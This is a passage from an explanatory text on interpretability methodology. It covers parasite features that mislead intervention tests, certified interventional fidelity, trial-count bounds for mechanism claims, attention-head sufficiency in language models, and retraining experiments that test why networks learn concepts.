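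Suppose the added unit $g$ is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". A second direction $n$ controls the verb. Negative values give "is", positive values give "are", and $n$ is −1 for both words. The analyst tests the sum $g + n$, which is −4 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Copying the sum from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence, while keeping the difference $g - n$ at −2, gives $g = 0$ and $n = 2$. The model now predicts "are". This makes gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses gender to decide that.

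The researchers call such a direction a parasite feature. They also found parasite features in real language models using linear mappings, in one task about grammatical agreement and another about adding two-digit numbers. Measuring how far the altered activations are from natural ones may not expose the problem, because the model normally uses the direction that controls the output.

The same thing could happen with a concept link. A vector fitted to photographs of grass might combine a direction that records grass, which later layers don't use, with another that pushes the output towards "husky". Moving the activations along the vector would raise the husky score and seem to confirm premise 3 of the link argument. Editing the input is a useful check. Replacing "man" with "woman" in the sentence itself leaves the verb as "is", and replacing the grass in the photograph would likewise leave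 the husky score unchanged. Pixel tests can therefore refute a claim about mechanism that an internal test appeared to support.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all matching interventions, this may not show where in the network each variable is represented. Locating the variables requires a further condition, which assigns each variable its own separate part of the network.

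### What a certificate covers

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes the statistics of internal experiments more rigorous. It treats each reported score as an average over a population of inputs and a population of interventions, both of which the analyst must declare. It then gives a range for that average that stays valid even if the analyst checks the results repeatedly and stops early. The method assumes that the scores lie between fixed limits and that the analyst samples from the declared populations or corrects for any departure from them.

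One experiment used a network that classifies handwritten digits and simplified versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee copied each retained unit's activation from one image to another with probability $p$ and measured how often the full and simplified networks still predicted the same digit.

| How the network was simplified | Agreement at $p = 0.1$ | Agreement at $p = 0.5$ |
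|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units with fitted formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With mild swaps, 64 runs were enough to certify that the version with the most variable units agrees with the full network at least 90% of the time. With severe swaps, none of the simplified versions reached 90%. Both results are sound, but they measure different things, just as erasure effects with grey and blurred baselines do. Asiaee states explicitly that the method solves the problem of estimation, not identification. A narrow range around 99% doesn't establish that the simplified network has the right causal structure.

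He and colleagues ask which claims about mechanism a finite number of experiments can settle at all. Their answer depends on $D^*$, the average amount of information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the closest one for which the claim is false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. Otherwise, for a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the expected number of trials is at least

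$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

For example, this is about 300 trials when the error rate is 5% and $D^* = 0.01$. Pixel tests have $D^* = 0$ for the claim that a network works like P and not like Q. Without noise, a single run with $h_1$ set to zero would show whether the network works like P or like Q.

In their own noisy example, a recurrent network and a simple chain of units produce the same outputs with the same probabilities at a chosen delay, although their internal connections differ. Experiments on inputs and outputs at that delay can't distinguish the two. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The recording has to include the right units, however. In a related network of four units, very different mechanisms produced identical data when one unit was left unrecorded.

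He and colleagues then tested claims about seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. A typical claim was that a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are enough to carry the answer in more than 90% of cases. Before each test, they recorded the claim, the candidate heads and the expected number of trials. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

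One successful group of heads proves that a group of that size is enough, but proving that no smaller group would work is much harder because it means testing every smaller group. Checking every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. The researchers established that one model needs exactly two heads to recall capital cities and two related models need exactly three, although all three were at least 99.9% accurate.

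These certificates depend on the declared experiments, the population of prompts, the threshold and the permitted error rate. They also cover only the claim as stated. For example, a certificate that a group of heads can carry the answer from one prompt to another establishes sufficiency, but doesn't show what the heads compute. He and colleagues note that the method needs only a record of successes and failures, so it also works for learned directions and sparse features. A parasite feature that changed the output reliably enough would therefore receive a certificate too. The certificate would be correct about the intervention's effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model normally uses the feature.

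### Why training produced a feature

All these experiments are done on a trained network, so at best they show what the network uses. To test a claim about why training led the network to use it, an analyst has to change the training.

The experiments in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* did not include any retraining, so two of the researchers' guesses are plausible but untested. One is their guess about woks and noodles, and the other is their suspicion that the similar skin colours in the network's icons of people reflect the training photographs.

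Even if a count confirmed that noodles appear more often with woks, the network's association between the two could have another cause, such as the resemblance between noodles and the curved metal of a wok. To test whether the difference in frequency is responsible, an analyst could train new networks on photographs in which noodles are equally common in both classes. If it is, noodles should shift the margin towards "wok" by less than before.

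Removing photographs also leaves the network with less to learn from, so as a control, the analyst should train other networks after removing the same number of wok photographs at random. The analyst should also train each version several times, because a difference between two single networks could be due to chance. He et al. found that language models trained the same way from different random starts can need different numbers of attention heads for the same task.

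The networks that Penzel and Denzler trained on biased cat and dog photographs provide better evidence about training, because the networks' response to fur colour changed when the researchers changed the link between fur colour and species. A similar experiment is possible with fireboats and lifeboats, two closely related ImageNet classes. Fireboats often have visible water jets, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* describes a training set that keeps fireboats only if a water-jet feature is active and lifeboats only if it is not. This leaves 1,406 training photographs, but the validation and test photographs still include fireboats without jets.

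If a network trained on the filtered set relied more on water jets than one trained on 1,406 unfiltered photographs, the stronger correlation would be a good explanation. But the filtering used a sparse autoencoder's "water jet" feature, so any other property that activates that feature would also differ between the two training sets.

Another approach is to remove influential photographs from the training data. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet and studied two concepts, snakes and the boundaries between finely detailed and smooth areas. They estimated how much each photograph had contributed to the network's ability to represent a concept, then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 photographs with the highest estimates and retrained the networks.

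After the researchers removed 10,000 photographs, about 8% of the training set, linear classifiers could still detect both concepts in the activations as accurately as before. Konz and colleagues conclude that the concepts come from many photographs rather than a few special ones. The evidence covers only one type of network and two concepts, and the test for boundaries used only 20 images, so it could have missed a moderate change. The experiment also measured only whether the activations contain information about a concept. The networks may have come to rely on that information more or less when choosing a label, and finding out would require a test of the class scores.

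What a retraining test can show also depends on which part is retrained. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studies networks that recognise individual animals. It removes all the photographs of one animal, then refits the linear classifier for a concept. The change in accuracy shows how much the concept vector depends on that animal. It does not show why the network learned to represent the concept, because that would require training the network itself without that animal's photographs.
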